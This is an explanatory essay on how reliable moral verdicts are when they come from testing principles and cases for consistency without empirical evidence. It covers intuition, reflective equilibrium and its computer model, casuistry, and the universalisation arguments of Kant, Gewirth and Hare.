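# How reliable are ethical verdicts reached by testing principles for consistency, without empirical evidence?

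## What is a consistency-tested moral verdict, and how does it differ from an evidence-based one?

A moral verdict is a judgement that an act, a policy or a state of affairs is right, wrong, permissible, better or worse. Sometimes a verdict follows from new information, as when a parent learns what smoking does to the lungs and concludes that it is wrong to offer a teenager a cigarette. At other times, a person learns nothing new but compares a moral claim with others she already accepts, finds that they cannot all be true, and gives one up. Much of academic ethics works the second way, as do many ordinary arguments ("you'd be furious if he did that to you").

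Philosophers have long worried about whether the second way leads to correct verdicts. W. D. Ross, a British intuitionist of the early and mid twentieth century, held that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science (quoted in Bedke, *Intuitionism in Ethics*). But a scientist who doubts a thermometer can test it in boiling water, while it is much less clear what a philosopher who doubts a conviction could check it against, apart from other convictions.

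Many of these convictions start as intuitions. A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them without their having consciously inferred it from other claims. Bedke compares this with perception. A stick dipped in water looks bent, even to someone who knows about refraction and believes that the stick is straight. In the same way, an intuition can be wrong, and having one is different from believing the claim. Some philosophers use the word more loosely. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that intuitions "are simply opinions". According to a comment under the online post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, the philosopher Edouard Machery sorts the field into three camps: those who tie intuitions to competence with concepts, those who think intuitions have a distinctive feel, and those who think they are just the everyday application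 of concepts. The perceptual sense is more useful for thinking about consistency because it allows a claim to keep seeming true after a person has stopped believing it.

An intuition can favour a principle or a case judgement. A principle is a moral claim that applies to many cases, while a case judgement is a moral verdict on one situation, real or imagined. Among Bedke's examples, the claim that physical distance from a person in need is not directly relevant is a principle. A verdict on whether someone may push a large man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, to save five people on the track, is a case judgement.

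### The dogs and the pigs

A consistency test checks whether a set of moral claims can all be true together, or whether someone judges like cases alike. Suppose a dog owner accepts that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor benefit. She condemns doing this to dogs but permits it for pigs. Her principle covers every act of this kind, whatever the victim's species, so the principle and her judgment about pigs cannot both be true.

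Because she applies the principle to dogs without hesitation, she can't say that she only ever meant it to protect human beings. Her verdicts on dogs and pigs don't contradict each other by themselves, since both could be true if the animals differed in some morally relevant way. But she owes an account of what dogs have that pigs lack.

She has done all this without visiting a farm or reading anything about the nervous system of pigs. The test needed no new empirical input, meaning information from observation, testimony or the results of action, beyond what a person needs to understand the claim. If she now changes her mind and condemns the treatment of pigs as well, her new verdict is consistency-tested, because she holds it as a result of checking how her moral claims fit together. The old practice may still seem harmless to her, just as the stick still looks bent to someone who knows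 it is straight.

She could also have removed the clash by giving up the principle, because consistency alone does not determine which claim to drop. Philosophers usually look for coherence, which requires the claims to support and explain one another as well as be consistent. Some revise their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other until they all fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

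### The nurse

Suppose a nurse with twenty years on surgical wards sees a patient about to sign a consent form while his son stands by the bed. She senses that the son is pressuring him to sign and that it would be wrong to go ahead, but she couldn't immediately say what made her think so. Perhaps the patient looked at his son before each answer.

Her intuition is evidence-based because experience of similar situations and feedback on earlier judgements have shaped it. She can also check it by finding a reason to send the son for coffee and asking the patient what he wants. Over the years she has had hundreds of such conversations, and some of them showed her that she had misread a shy man or an anxious daughter. The post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* uses chess as an example. A grandmaster's feeling that a position favours white is worth far more than a beginner's, because grandmasters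 have analysed a great many positions and learned from their wins and losses.

A method's reliability is the share of its verdicts that are correct, over the range of questions people use it on. The range matters because a nurse might be right nine times in ten about elderly surgical patients and do no better than chance with teenagers. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on how to justify choices, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that where feedback is poor, an intuition about what to choose is weak evidence of good reasons that a person cannot yet put into words. The essay gives two grounds on which someone might call an intuition reliable. She may have had rich feedback on many similar questions, even if nobody counted her hits and misses, or she may have checked her past guesses and found that most were correct.

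Calibrating a method means checking it against independent answers. One objection is that calibrating intuitions is pointless, because anyone who has an independent answer doesn't need the intuition. In the discussion around *When intuitions are useful*, a commenter replies that people could calibrate their intuitions on questions that have independent answers and then rely on those intuitions elsewhere. A simpler reply, from the nurse's case, is that the independent answer often arrives too late, after the patient has signed.

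The dog owner reached her verdict by applying a little logic to claims she already held, while the nurse drew on a long run of patients. The larger difference is that the nurse often finds out later whether she was right. A contradiction gives the dog owner some feedback, since it shows that at least one of her claims is false, but once she has dropped a claim, she should not expect a later event to show that she dropped the right one.

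Consistency testing, however, has the wider scope. A person can test any set of moral claims that she understands, including claims about situations nobody has lived through. In one of Bedke's cases, the question is whether a world of ten billion people with a high quality of life is worse than a world of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living but whose total welfare is greater. Experience on a hospital ward doesn't prepare anyone to answer that, because trained intuition is mostly limited to cases like those that trained it, and perhaps some slightly beyond them.

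They also go wrong in different ways. A person's claims can pass a consistency test and all be mistaken. If the dog owner decides that severe suffering for a minor benefit is acceptable for dogs as well as pigs, the contradiction disappears and the view passes. Trained intuition tends to go wrong when the cases change. If the nurse moves to a hospital where many families make medical decisions together, she may mistake deference for coercion. Intuition can also be wrong from the start if the feedback that trained it was lopsided. The nurse will remember patients who gave in and never complained as patients who agreed freely.

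### Why the line is one of degree

This contrast is close to an older one in philosophy, between a priori and empirical claims. A claim is a priori if thinking alone can justify it, once a person understands the concepts. It is empirical, or a posteriori, if its justification needs experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* contrasts "all bachelors are unmarried" with "all bachelors are untidy". Understanding the first claim is enough to justify believing it. Justifying belief in the second requires observing many bachelors or hearing about their habits from someone else, which arguably counts as experience too.

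Calling consistency tests "a priori" and trained intuitions "empirical" is only roughly right, because nobody grasps "bachelor", let alone "suffering", without some experience of the world. The standard view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, sets aside whatever experience a person needs merely to understand a claim. That convention is reasonable, but with moral concepts it is hard to say where understanding stops. Someone who has never been in serious pain may use the phrase "severe suffering" correctly for decades and then have a kidney stone. If she now takes the principle about suffering more seriously, the convention doesn't clearly settle whether she has gained evidence for it or has only just understood it.

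Most consistency tests also rely on factual premises. The dog owner already believed that pigs can suffer severely and that the benefit in question was minor, and she reached neither belief by reasoning. If she had believed that pigs feel nothing, she could have consistently permitted the same treatment of them, but she would have been wrong about pigs. So although she found the inconsistency a priori, her conclusion about pigs is partly empirical. Everyday verdicts are often like this. In an example Bedke takes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, a person who doesn't know what smoking does might fully understand the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke, but not be justified in believing it.

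The nurse's verdict, in turn, depends on a principle, roughly that consent under pressure does not license an operation. If the patient later tells her that his son threatened him, that confirms the pressure but not the principle. She can also test her trained intuitions for consistency. She might notice that she steps in when sons apply the pressure but keeps quiet when surgeons do, and her next verdict would then draw on both methods.

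### Intuitions that predict and intuitions that express

Asking how reliable a consistency-tested verdict is assumes that the intuitions used in the test can be reliable or unreliable. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* denies this for a large class of intuitions. Reliability does matter for the intuitions the post calls predictors, which a person offers as a sign of something else, such as a stranger's untrustworthiness or what she herself would believe after a few more years of thought. Predictors are sometimes unreliable. For example, medium-sized objects shaped human intuitions about physics, so the strangeness of quantum mechanics is a weak argument against it.

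Other intuitions are normative expressions, in which the speaker reports how compelling she finds a claim. The post's examples include the law of noncontradiction, which holds that a claim and its denial can't both be true, and the widespread distaste for preferring Bedke's enormous, barely happy world. According to the post, it would be bizarre to dismiss someone's confidence in noncontradiction because she has no experience of worlds with a different logic. She might still be wrong to hold it, but asking about the "reliability" of such an intuition is a category error. DiGiovanni uses the same distinction and refers readers to the post for it.

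The same words can express either kind of verdict. Someone who calls it counterintuitive to push the man off the footbridge may mean that her reaction is evidence of a moral difference she cannot yet name between pushing him and diverting a trolley with a switch. That is a prediction, and according to the post, critics of the intuition have plausibly undermined it. She may instead mean that the wrongness of pushing is compelling in itself, with no deeper difference behind it. Or she may mean that her judgement is one of several that fit together and that she expects to keep in reflective equilibrium. The post treats this last reading much like the second, though "expects to keep" sounds like a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

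One commenter objects to the label "normative", arguing that the second class consists of semantic intuitions, which are intuitions about what people's own words mean. On this view, a claim like "other things being equal, suffering is bad" is true by definition. In *Philosophical Intuitions*, Fedyk makes a related distinction between intuitions as information about a person's concept and as information about whether some property is really present. If the commenter is right, a consistency test on the dog owner's principle mostly clarifies what she means by "wrong". The reply under *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* gives the stronger argument, which is that a person can know what "bad" means and still fail to see anything bad about suffering. This mistake differs in kind from wondering why bachelors are unmarried, because the person understands the word but lacks the relevant attitude.

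Moral realism, the view that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, poses a more serious challenge. The post concedes in a footnote that when realists express how compelling a moral claim is, they are offering their intuition as a predictor of moral truth. The dog owner's principle is then correct or incorrect, and it makes sense to ask how often intuitions of that kind are correct. So the charge of a category error holds only if there is no independent moral truth to track. Realists who reject the charge have to explain why a claim's seeming true to someone who is only thinking should correlate with its being true. Moffett (2025), in *The Indispensability of Intuitions*, defends the view that people have such a source of non-experiential evidence and that there is nothing mystical about it. Machery thinks that intuitions vary too much across cultures, and with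 the wording of a thought experiment, to be trusted. Climenhaga, in *When are intuitions a good guide to reality*, answers that there are legitimate ways to sort the reliable ones from the rest.

Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral statements are neither true nor false, cannot use "correct" in the realist's sense. But they can still judge a person's intuition by how well it predicts her own later attitudes. The dog owner finds her principle compelling today. Tomorrow a friend asks her for a large and very painful tattoo, she sees nothing wrong in agreeing, and she realises that her principle, as stated, forbids it. Her intuition about the principle therefore predicted her considered view poorly, whether or not there are moral facts.

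## How is a moral principle tested for consistency?

The dog owner compared a principle with a case when she noticed that her principle forbids a painful tattoo. She could instead have compared the principle with another of her principles, or compared two cases without mentioning a principle. Any of these comparisons can reveal an inconsistency, but she still has to decide how to resolve it, and the process usually requires some facts.

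### Principle against principle

Suppose the dog owner also believes that farmers may treat their own livestock however they like. This sounds like a flat contradiction of her principle about suffering. But a principle that forbids one kind of act and a principle that permits another are compatible as long as no act is of both kinds. To derive a contradiction, she needs a third claim:

1. It is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor benefit.
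2. Farmers may treat their own livestock however they like.
3. Some ways of treating a farmer's own pigs cause severe suffering for a minor benefit.

It follows that some acts are both wrong and permissible. She can avoid this by dropping either principle, by restricting one of them (farmers may do as they like, short of cruelty), or by denying the third claim, which is where a fact about pigs comes in. If she believed that pigs feel no pain, she could keep both principles. Much depends on how far she means her principles to reach, though. If they cover imaginary acts as well as real ones, as philosophers often intend, it is enough that a farm animal could suffer in this way, and she needs to know almost nothing about actual pigs. (A single principle may also conflict with itself once everyone acts on it, which is what Kant's universalisation test looks for.)

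Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, found a conflict between two principles in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and never resolved it. He found it hard to deny that a person should aim at her own greatest happiness, and equally hard to deny that she should aim at everyone's. The principles lead to opposite verdicts whenever a sacrifice would leave her worse off but help others more than it harmed her. Here too the conflict depends on a fact, since there would be no such cases if a just God repaid every sacrifice after death. Sidgwick did not think ethics alone could establish that such a God exists.

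Sidgwick also thought that consistency is not enough. He said that before treating a principle as self-evident, people should make its terms clear and precise, check that it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, check that it is consistent with the other principles they accept as self-evident, and find out whether equally competent judges agree with it. The words "severe" and "minor" make it hard for the dog owner's principle to meet the first requirement. Reflection may show her that the principle appeals to her mostly because she lives with dogs. Her belief about farmers matters only for the consistency requirement. To find out whether other competent people agree with her, she has to ask them, so that test needs empirical evidence even if she uses none about pigs.

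### Principle against case

Philosophers also test a principle by working out what it implies about a particular case and asking whether they can accept the result. Galan Tames (2018), in *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, gives the example of someone who believes that people should never lie, and then thinks of a person who lied to a Nazi official to prevent a murder. She can keep the principle and condemn the lie, reject the principle, or modify it to allow lies that save a life.

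With the pigs, the dog owner might reason as follows. It is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor benefit. Keeping a sow in a stall too narrow to turn round in causes her severe suffering, and the benefit is slightly cheaper bacon, which is minor. So it is wrong to keep sows this way. If the dog owner had always thought that the practice was fine, she now has four options:

- She can accept the verdict and change her mind about the stalls.
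- She can reject the principle, but then she needs some other explanation of what is wrong with treating dogs like this.
- She can narrow the principle. Limiting it to suffering without consent would take care of the tattoo but not the sow, so she would need something like a limit to companion animals.
- She can dispute a premise about the case, for instance by denying that the sow suffers severely.

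Whether the sow suffers is a question of fact, and a vet would know more about it than a philosopher. Calling cheaper bacon a minor benefit combines a fact with a moral judgement. A shopper could work out how much money she saves, but "minor" here means something like "too small to justify the suffering".

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May mention a similar argument against eating meat from factory farms. It starts from the principle that causing pain is wrong "unless there is a good enough reason". Almost anyone can agree to this, because it leaves open which reasons are good enough. Kumar and May point out that principles often leave so much room for interpretation that people can read them strictly to condemn behaviour they already disapprove of.

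Philosophers disagree about whether to give up the principle or the case judgement when the two conflict. Many reject the principle that people should always do as much good as they can because it seems to permit a surgeon to kill a healthy pedestrian and use his organs to save five patients. But Michael Huemer, whom Galan Tames cites, argues that the intuition against Derek Parfit's enormous, barely happy world is unreliable, and he accepts that such a world would be better. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, quotes Frances Kamm's advice not to dismiss case judgements just because they conflict with a simple principle, but to assume that some other principle can account for all of them. If the dog owner followed this advice, she would keep both her verdicts for now and look for a principle that separates dogs from pigs.

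### Case against case

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a procedure, moral consistency reasoning, that doesn't require anyone to state a principle. Their main example, which Paulo retells, comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The family began to nurse him, but the mother concluded that they would have to surrender him because the Nazis would murder them all if they found out. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She was repelled by the thought of that family giving Marius up, and she could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men. The family decided to help Jan despite the risk.

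Campbell and Kumar call the mother's two reactions practically inconsistent, meaning that the cases are similar and that nobody could act on both responses if they were a single case. A family can't both surrender and shelter the same man. Such responses may be beliefs, emotions or motivations. Since one of the mother's reactions was about Jan and the other about Marius, they contradict each other logically only if she also believes that nothing morally relevant separates the cases and that such cases call for the same judgement.

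Campbell and Kumar divide the process into five steps, in which fast intuitive reactions alternate with slow, deliberate reasoning. Paulo goes through them using Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving in a distant country:

1. A person reacts quickly to each case. She thinks that she must save the drowning child even if it ruins her new suit, but that she may spend her spare money on luxuries instead of feeding the starving child.
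2. She notices that the cases look alike although her reactions differ, and she suggests a difference that might explain this, such as distance.
3. She consults her intuitions about that difference. If distance doesn't seem to matter morally, she feels the inconsistency and wants to get rid of it.
4. She either revises whichever response is less tenable, and stops, or thinks of another possible difference.
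5. If she has thought of another difference, she tests it on a new case and begins again. To the objection that only one person can save the drowning child while many could feed the starving one, Singer replied by adding bystanders to the pond who do nothing.

The dog owner would begin with her horror at a dog in a cage too small to turn round in and her indifference to the sow. Perhaps she reacts differently because dogs are companions. To test this, she can imagine a stray that nobody has ever loved, or a pig that sleeps in someone's kitchen. If the stray's suffering seems just as bad as her own dog's, companionship doesn't explain the difference. She might then suggest that pigs feel less pain than dogs, but she would need evidence about pigs, not more imagined cases, to check this. Depending on what she finds, she may condemn both practices, permit both, or keep her two verdicts along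 with a difference that passed the tests.

The dog owner may also never start reasoning this way, because someone who has never thought of pigs as belonging with dogs may feel no inconsistency. Paulo observes that the mother could think of Jan as "one of us", a fellow Norwegian, and that she might not have changed her mind about an outsider. He replies that people can use the same reasoning to ask whether it is right to leave someone outside the group. That is a good question for the dog owner, but she would answer it with more intuitions of the same kind.

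### Which judgement should give way?

The advice to revise the "less tenable" response is little help to someone who doesn't know which response that is. Paulo complains that most philosophers who reason from cases are not very explicit about how they resolve inconsistencies or get from verdicts on cases to principles. Singer expected his readers to give up their verdict on the starving child, but a reader who decided that he may also leave the drowning child in the pond would be equally consistent.

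Paulo also objects that moral problems usually come one at a time, so a person has to remember or invent a second case before she can use moral consistency reasoning. Paulo's other objection is that the method doesn't apply to some dilemmas. For example, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces. Both options seemed right, and they were too different for his responses to them to be inconsistent, so he had no response to correct.

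His own method, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, borrows from the common law. Casuistry is moral reasoning from settled cases to new ones. A person describes the case, states the moral question, reasons about it, formulates a tentative rule to answer it, and derives her verdict from that rule. She then applies the rule to later cases, much as a judge follows a precedent. In Jan's case, the rule is roughly that a family may put itself at risk when this is necessary to help someone in danger, as long as there is a considerable chance of helping him without sacrificing the family, and whether there was such a chance is a factual question.

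If the rule doesn't seem to fit a new case, she may narrow it, which lawyers call distinguishing. Paulo takes two constraints on this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case. These constraints stop people from inventing a new rule for every awkward case, but they wouldn't stop the dog owner from narrowing hers to exclude other animals. If she first formulated her rule when thinking about a dog, she can add the words "to a companion animal", and the narrower rule still justifies condemning what happened to the dog. To find out whether companionship matters, she has to compare cases again, which Paulo leaves to moral consistency reasoning.

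Paulo also accepts that someone could place Jan's case under "help those who are in danger" or under "protect your family", with opposite results. His method makes it easier to see what a person has decided and to hold her to it later, but it doesn't settle which of two conflicting judgements she should give up.

### Revising in both directions

In reflective equilibrium, neither principles nor judgements about cases take automatic priority, and a person repeatedly adjusts each to fit the other until neither needs to change. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, call her starting views "commitments". These can include general claims as well as verdicts on cases, so the process can include all the comparisons described so far.

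In narrow reflective equilibrium, the dog owner only has to make her principles and commitments fit each other. Wide reflective equilibrium adds background theories, which might include the biology of pain or a philosophical account of what makes a life go well. People typically hold these theories fixed while they revise the rest. If the biology she accepts implies that pigs feel pain, she can no longer defend her verdict on the sow by supposing that they don't. The wide version therefore takes facts into account, but its result can only be as good as the theories a person brings to it.

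None of this says how much a neat principle is worth compared with a firmly held verdict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, had to answer that question in order to turn the loop into a procedure that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, together with the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. These may conflict, as long as she doesn't accept both a sentence and its own negation. Her theory is a set of principles from the same pool, and it must be fully consistent. The program then scores each combination of theory and commitments from 0 to 1 on three measures:

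- **Account** is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each implication on which she has no commitment.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies with how few principles. A theory with a single principle gets full marks.
- **Faithfulness** is how far she has kept her initial commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each one that she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones.

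For account and faithfulness, the program divides the total penalty by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, a small misfit costs very little. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine the measures like this:

overall score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Starting from the initial commitments, the program finds the theory that gives the highest overall score. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always ends.

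The formula from Beisbart and colleagues is easy to apply to a small version of the dog and pig case, which they don't discuss. Take a pool of three sentences: the principle about suffering, "it is wrong to treat the dog like this" and "it is wrong to treat the pig like this". Suppose the principle implies both verdicts. The dog owner starts by accepting the principle and the verdict on the dog, and denying the verdict on the pig. She gets the highest possible score, 0.989, by keeping the principle and accepting both verdicts. If she gives up the principle and keeps her original verdicts, her score can be at most 0.95, because no single principle in the pool implies both of them.

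A fourth sentence could state that causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong if the victim is a companion animal and permissible if it is any other animal. This principle implies both of her original verdicts and is incompatible with the general principle. With it added, a theory with either principle gets the same top score of 0.994, and the program would choose between them at random, so adding one principle is enough to undo the case for the pig.

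The example assumes that pigs suffer. In the model, such facts belong in the list of arguments, which stays fixed while the commitments and the theory change.

The result also depends on the weights. A person who gave faithfulness more weight would be slower to abandon her starting point. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, the weights depend on the topic, or each person may choose her own. They admit that if people choose their own, the method may seem quite arbitrary. So the model determines which judgement should be given up, apart from ties, but only after someone has decided how much weight to give simplicity.

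### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Beisbart and colleagues worked through four sets of initial commitments using a pool of seven sentences. Three of the sets led to the same final state, including one that began with a hidden contradiction. The fourth was evenly balanced between two incompatible principles, and random choices along the way selected one of them.

They also ran the program on 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of these runs, it stopped at a state with the highest score possible for that starting point. When they varied the weights at random for the four original sets, it did so in 88% of runs. These results suggest that the loop searches well. But the score includes faithfulness to a person's own initial commitments, so two people can both reach their highest possible score and still disagree.

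Later simulations with the same model addressed disagreement directly and gave more weight to account. They used two random starting points for each of 13,000 randomly generated topics. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting point led to exactly one state that had the highest possible score and a perfect match between theory and commitments. In 648 of those pairs, or about 27%, both starting points led to the same state. Other pairs moved closer without reaching the same state. Among the pairs that reached such states, the share with compatible commitments, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

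Another set of simulations tried every possible starting point on 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to such a state, but they led to only about 22 different final states. Even so, on every topic, each sentence in the pool appeared in at least one final state and its negation appeared in another. The simulated people never discussed their conclusions with each other, and discussion might have brought some of them closer together.

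Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model to find out when a community would reach a shared equilibrium. They guaranteed that each member would reach an individual equilibrium and put many constraints on how members deliberated, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on even a small number of equilibria.

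## Can logic alone produce a moral verdict?

In every test so far, the dog owner began with moral claims and found that some of them were inconsistent with each other. If she had begun with none, she would have learned very little from logic. She could work out that if keeping sows in narrow stalls is wrong, then it is wrong, or that if it would be wrong not to feed her dog, she ought to feed him. Someone could accept both and still treat animals however he liked. Immanuel Kant, Alan Gewirth and R. M. Hare tried to get more out of consistency by starting from what a person commits herself to when she acts, or when she says that somebody ought to do something.

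### Kant's false promise

Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that before acting a person should examine her maxim, which is the principle she would be acting on. It includes what she will do and why, and usually the circumstances. Under his Formula of Universal Law, she may act on the maxim only if she can at the same time will that it become a universal law. His best-known example is a man who needs money and knows that he could never repay a loan. The test goes like this:

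1. The man states his maxim: when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get it.
2. He universalises it and imagines that everyone who needs money makes such promises.
3. He works out what would happen. Nobody would believe a promise of repayment, and lenders, in Kant's words, "would only laugh at any such assertion as vain pretense".
4. He finds the contradiction. He intends to get money by making a promise, and he is also willing a world in which such a promise would get him nothing.

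The third step depends on how people respond to broken promises. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explicitly states the premise that promises secure loans only because lenders believe them, and that lenders believe them only if they are normally true. If people were so forgetful that they kept lending however often they lost their money, everyone could make false promises and still get loans. The maxim would then pass, though lenders would be worse off than they are now. It is obvious without research that people aren't like this, but it is still a fact about people rather than a truth of logic.

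Philosophers also disagree about what kind of contradiction this is. On the logical reading, the man is trying to imagine a world in which everyone makes a certain kind of promise and that kind of promise doesn't exist. This reading works for promises, which exist only as long as people mostly follow the rules, but not for violence. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills babies that cry more than average at night so that she can get some sleep. However many mothers did this, killing would remain possible, so there is no logical contradiction.

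Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if universalising it would defeat its stated purpose. For example, a man who plans to murder a rival for a job wants to keep the job as well as get it, but if everyone who wanted a job killed for it, he would be the next victim. But Korsgaard admits that the practical reading has trouble ruling out killing for revenge. The avenger only wants his enemy dead, and he would achieve that even if every other avenger did the same.

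On either reading, the man who makes a false promise contradicts himself only if he also wills that everyone act as he does. In the real world, where most people are honest, his plan to lie may well work, so he needs a reason to care about the imaginary one. Korsgaard takes the Formula to test whether a reason is sufficient, since a sufficient reason for him would be sufficient for anyone in his position. Kant himself held that moral truths are synthetic, meaning that they don't follow from logic and definitions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), although he thought that reason alone could establish them. Parfit (2006), in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*, argues that there is a gap in Kant's argument for the Formula. Kant infers that because a moral law applies to people whatever they want, it can restrict only the form of their maxims. This doesn't follow, because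 a law such as "prevent suffering" could also apply to people whatever they want, and it isn't purely formal.

### Is the test empty?

In another of Kant's examples, a man considers keeping a deposit left with him. If everyone did this, nobody would leave deposits. G. W. F. Hegel replied in an essay of 1803 that a world without deposits is not contradictory. On Hegel's account, Kant finds a contradiction only because he has already assumed that deposits, and the property they depend on, should exist. Hegel complained that Kant says nothing about the interesting question of why there should be property at all.

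Korsgaard answers that Hegel looked for the contradiction in the wrong place. A world without deposits is consistent. The contradiction is that the man uses the deposit system to enrich himself while willing a world without it. Kant doesn't have to assume that everybody values deposits, because this man needs them for his own scheme.

This answer works well when the wrongdoer is a free rider, but it depends on his purpose. Suppose a woman keeps money deposited with her because she hates private property and hopes to discredit the system. If everyone who shared her aim did the same, she would succeed. Her maxim therefore passes the test, and if it is wrong, that must be because deposits are worth having or because she has wronged the depositor. So Hegel was right that the test can't show whether a practice deserves to survive. Korsgaard says the test works best for the temptation to make an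 exception of oneself, and she does not claim that it handles every kind of wrong.

*Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, an article on Hegel's later *Philosophy of Right*, describes Kantians and Hegelians as being in a stand-off. It also separates what philosophers usually discuss as one objection into three connected ones.

### How the wording decides the verdict

F. H. Bradley, a British follower of Hegel, thought that even helping the poor would fail Kant's test, because if everyone did it there would soon be no poor people to help. Korsgaard convincingly replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty achieves this better than any donation.

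A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid the traffic can't use the same reply. If everyone who wanted to avoid the traffic left at six, the roads would be jammed then, and her purpose would fail just as the false promiser's did. Korsgaard says that the test forbids exactly those actions that work only because they are exceptional. Leaving early is one of them, but it is harmless. The commuter could restate her maxim as "I will travel when the roads are quiet", which may even be what she meant all along. This version passes because people could spread their journeys over the day. But a philosopher who insists on it probably does so because he already knows that leaving early isn't wrong.

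*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022), which turns Kant's test into a computer program, mentions a dispute over how to word a maxim. Suppose a man wants to marry another man and share his life with him. Some critics start his maxim with "When I am a man" and say that it fails, because if all men married men, people would stop having children. It isn't obvious that this would defeat the man's purpose, since he could still spend his life with his husband. Kantians often respond by starting the maxim with "When I love a man" instead. Singh grants that finding this wording requires knowing that people generally marry for love.

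Bad maxims can pass the consistency test if they are narrow enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so lenders could go on trusting other borrowers. If John Doe worries that lenders will learn to avoid people with his name, he can add his date of birth to the maxim. Singh admits that we need an account of which circumstances are morally relevant before we can make the obvious objection that a man's name has nothing to do with whether he may lie. The dog owner had the same difficulty when she considered limiting her principle to companion animals.

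Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent such tailoring. But the description of the act can also be tailored. In Olson's example, a murderer truthfully describes her act as destroying a collection of cells, and her maxim may pass the test. Olson concludes that choosing the right description may still require moral intuition.

### From agency to rights

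Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to avoid relying on imaginary worlds. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict herself. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, outline the argument, which an agent is supposed to go through in the first person:

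1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I am motivated to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

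The first four steps are about what the agent wants and needs, but in the fifth, other people acquire a duty. We can test that inference with the case of a chess player who needs her queen to win. Given her purpose, she ought to protect it, but it doesn't follow that her opponent ought to leave it alone.

Gewirth's defence is that if I ought to do something, then "in the same sense and the same criterion" I ought to be free to do it, and other people ought not to prevent me. But the criterion behind the chess player's "ought" is her own wish to win. By that criterion, her opponent ought not to take her queen, and he can agree with this and still take it. If both players generalise as in step 6, they conclude that each ought to leave the other's queen alone, judged by the other's purposes, and they can go on playing as before.

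A defender might say that the queen is a bad comparison, because the player can lose it and still do other things, whereas she can't do anything without some freedom and well-being. This explains why she cares much more about them than about her queen, but not why anyone else should care about them. If two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will hold only one of them, each may fight for it, and hope that the other lets go, without believing that the other has a duty to drown. One sailor's desperate need gives the other a duty only if people should respect each other's necessary goods, which is very close to the conclusion Gewirth wanted to prove.

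### Hare's fanatic

Hare, an English philosopher, began with moral language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thought moral statements were akin to commands. On his theory, universal prescriptivism, someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the act, and so commits herself to doing it if she can. She is also prescribing it for every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it. This includes imaginary situations in which the act is done to her.

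In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a man who is owed money by one person and owes money to another. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. The man would like to say that he ought to have his debtor locked up, but then he has to accept that his own creditor ought to do the same to him. He doesn't want to go to prison, so he can't sincerely prescribe this, and he has to withdraw his claim about his debtor. The dog owner could ask herself in the same way whether she is willing to prescribe narrow stalls for a situation in which she would be the sow.

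The creditor can't consistently exempt himself from a principle he applies to his debtor, but he gives up his claim because he dislikes prison. Hare acknowledged that a moral argument needs facts and people's inclinations as well as logic, and added that a person needs enough imagination to put himself in someone else's place.

Hare also saw that some people have unusual inclinations. He described a Nazi who wants to kill all Jews and then learns that he is of Jewish descent. Hare supposed that most Nazis would then change their minds. A few might say that they and their families should die too. Hare called such people fanatics. A fanatic cares more about his ideal than about anybody's interests, including his own. He passes the test because he understands the principle, knows the facts and accepts the consequences.

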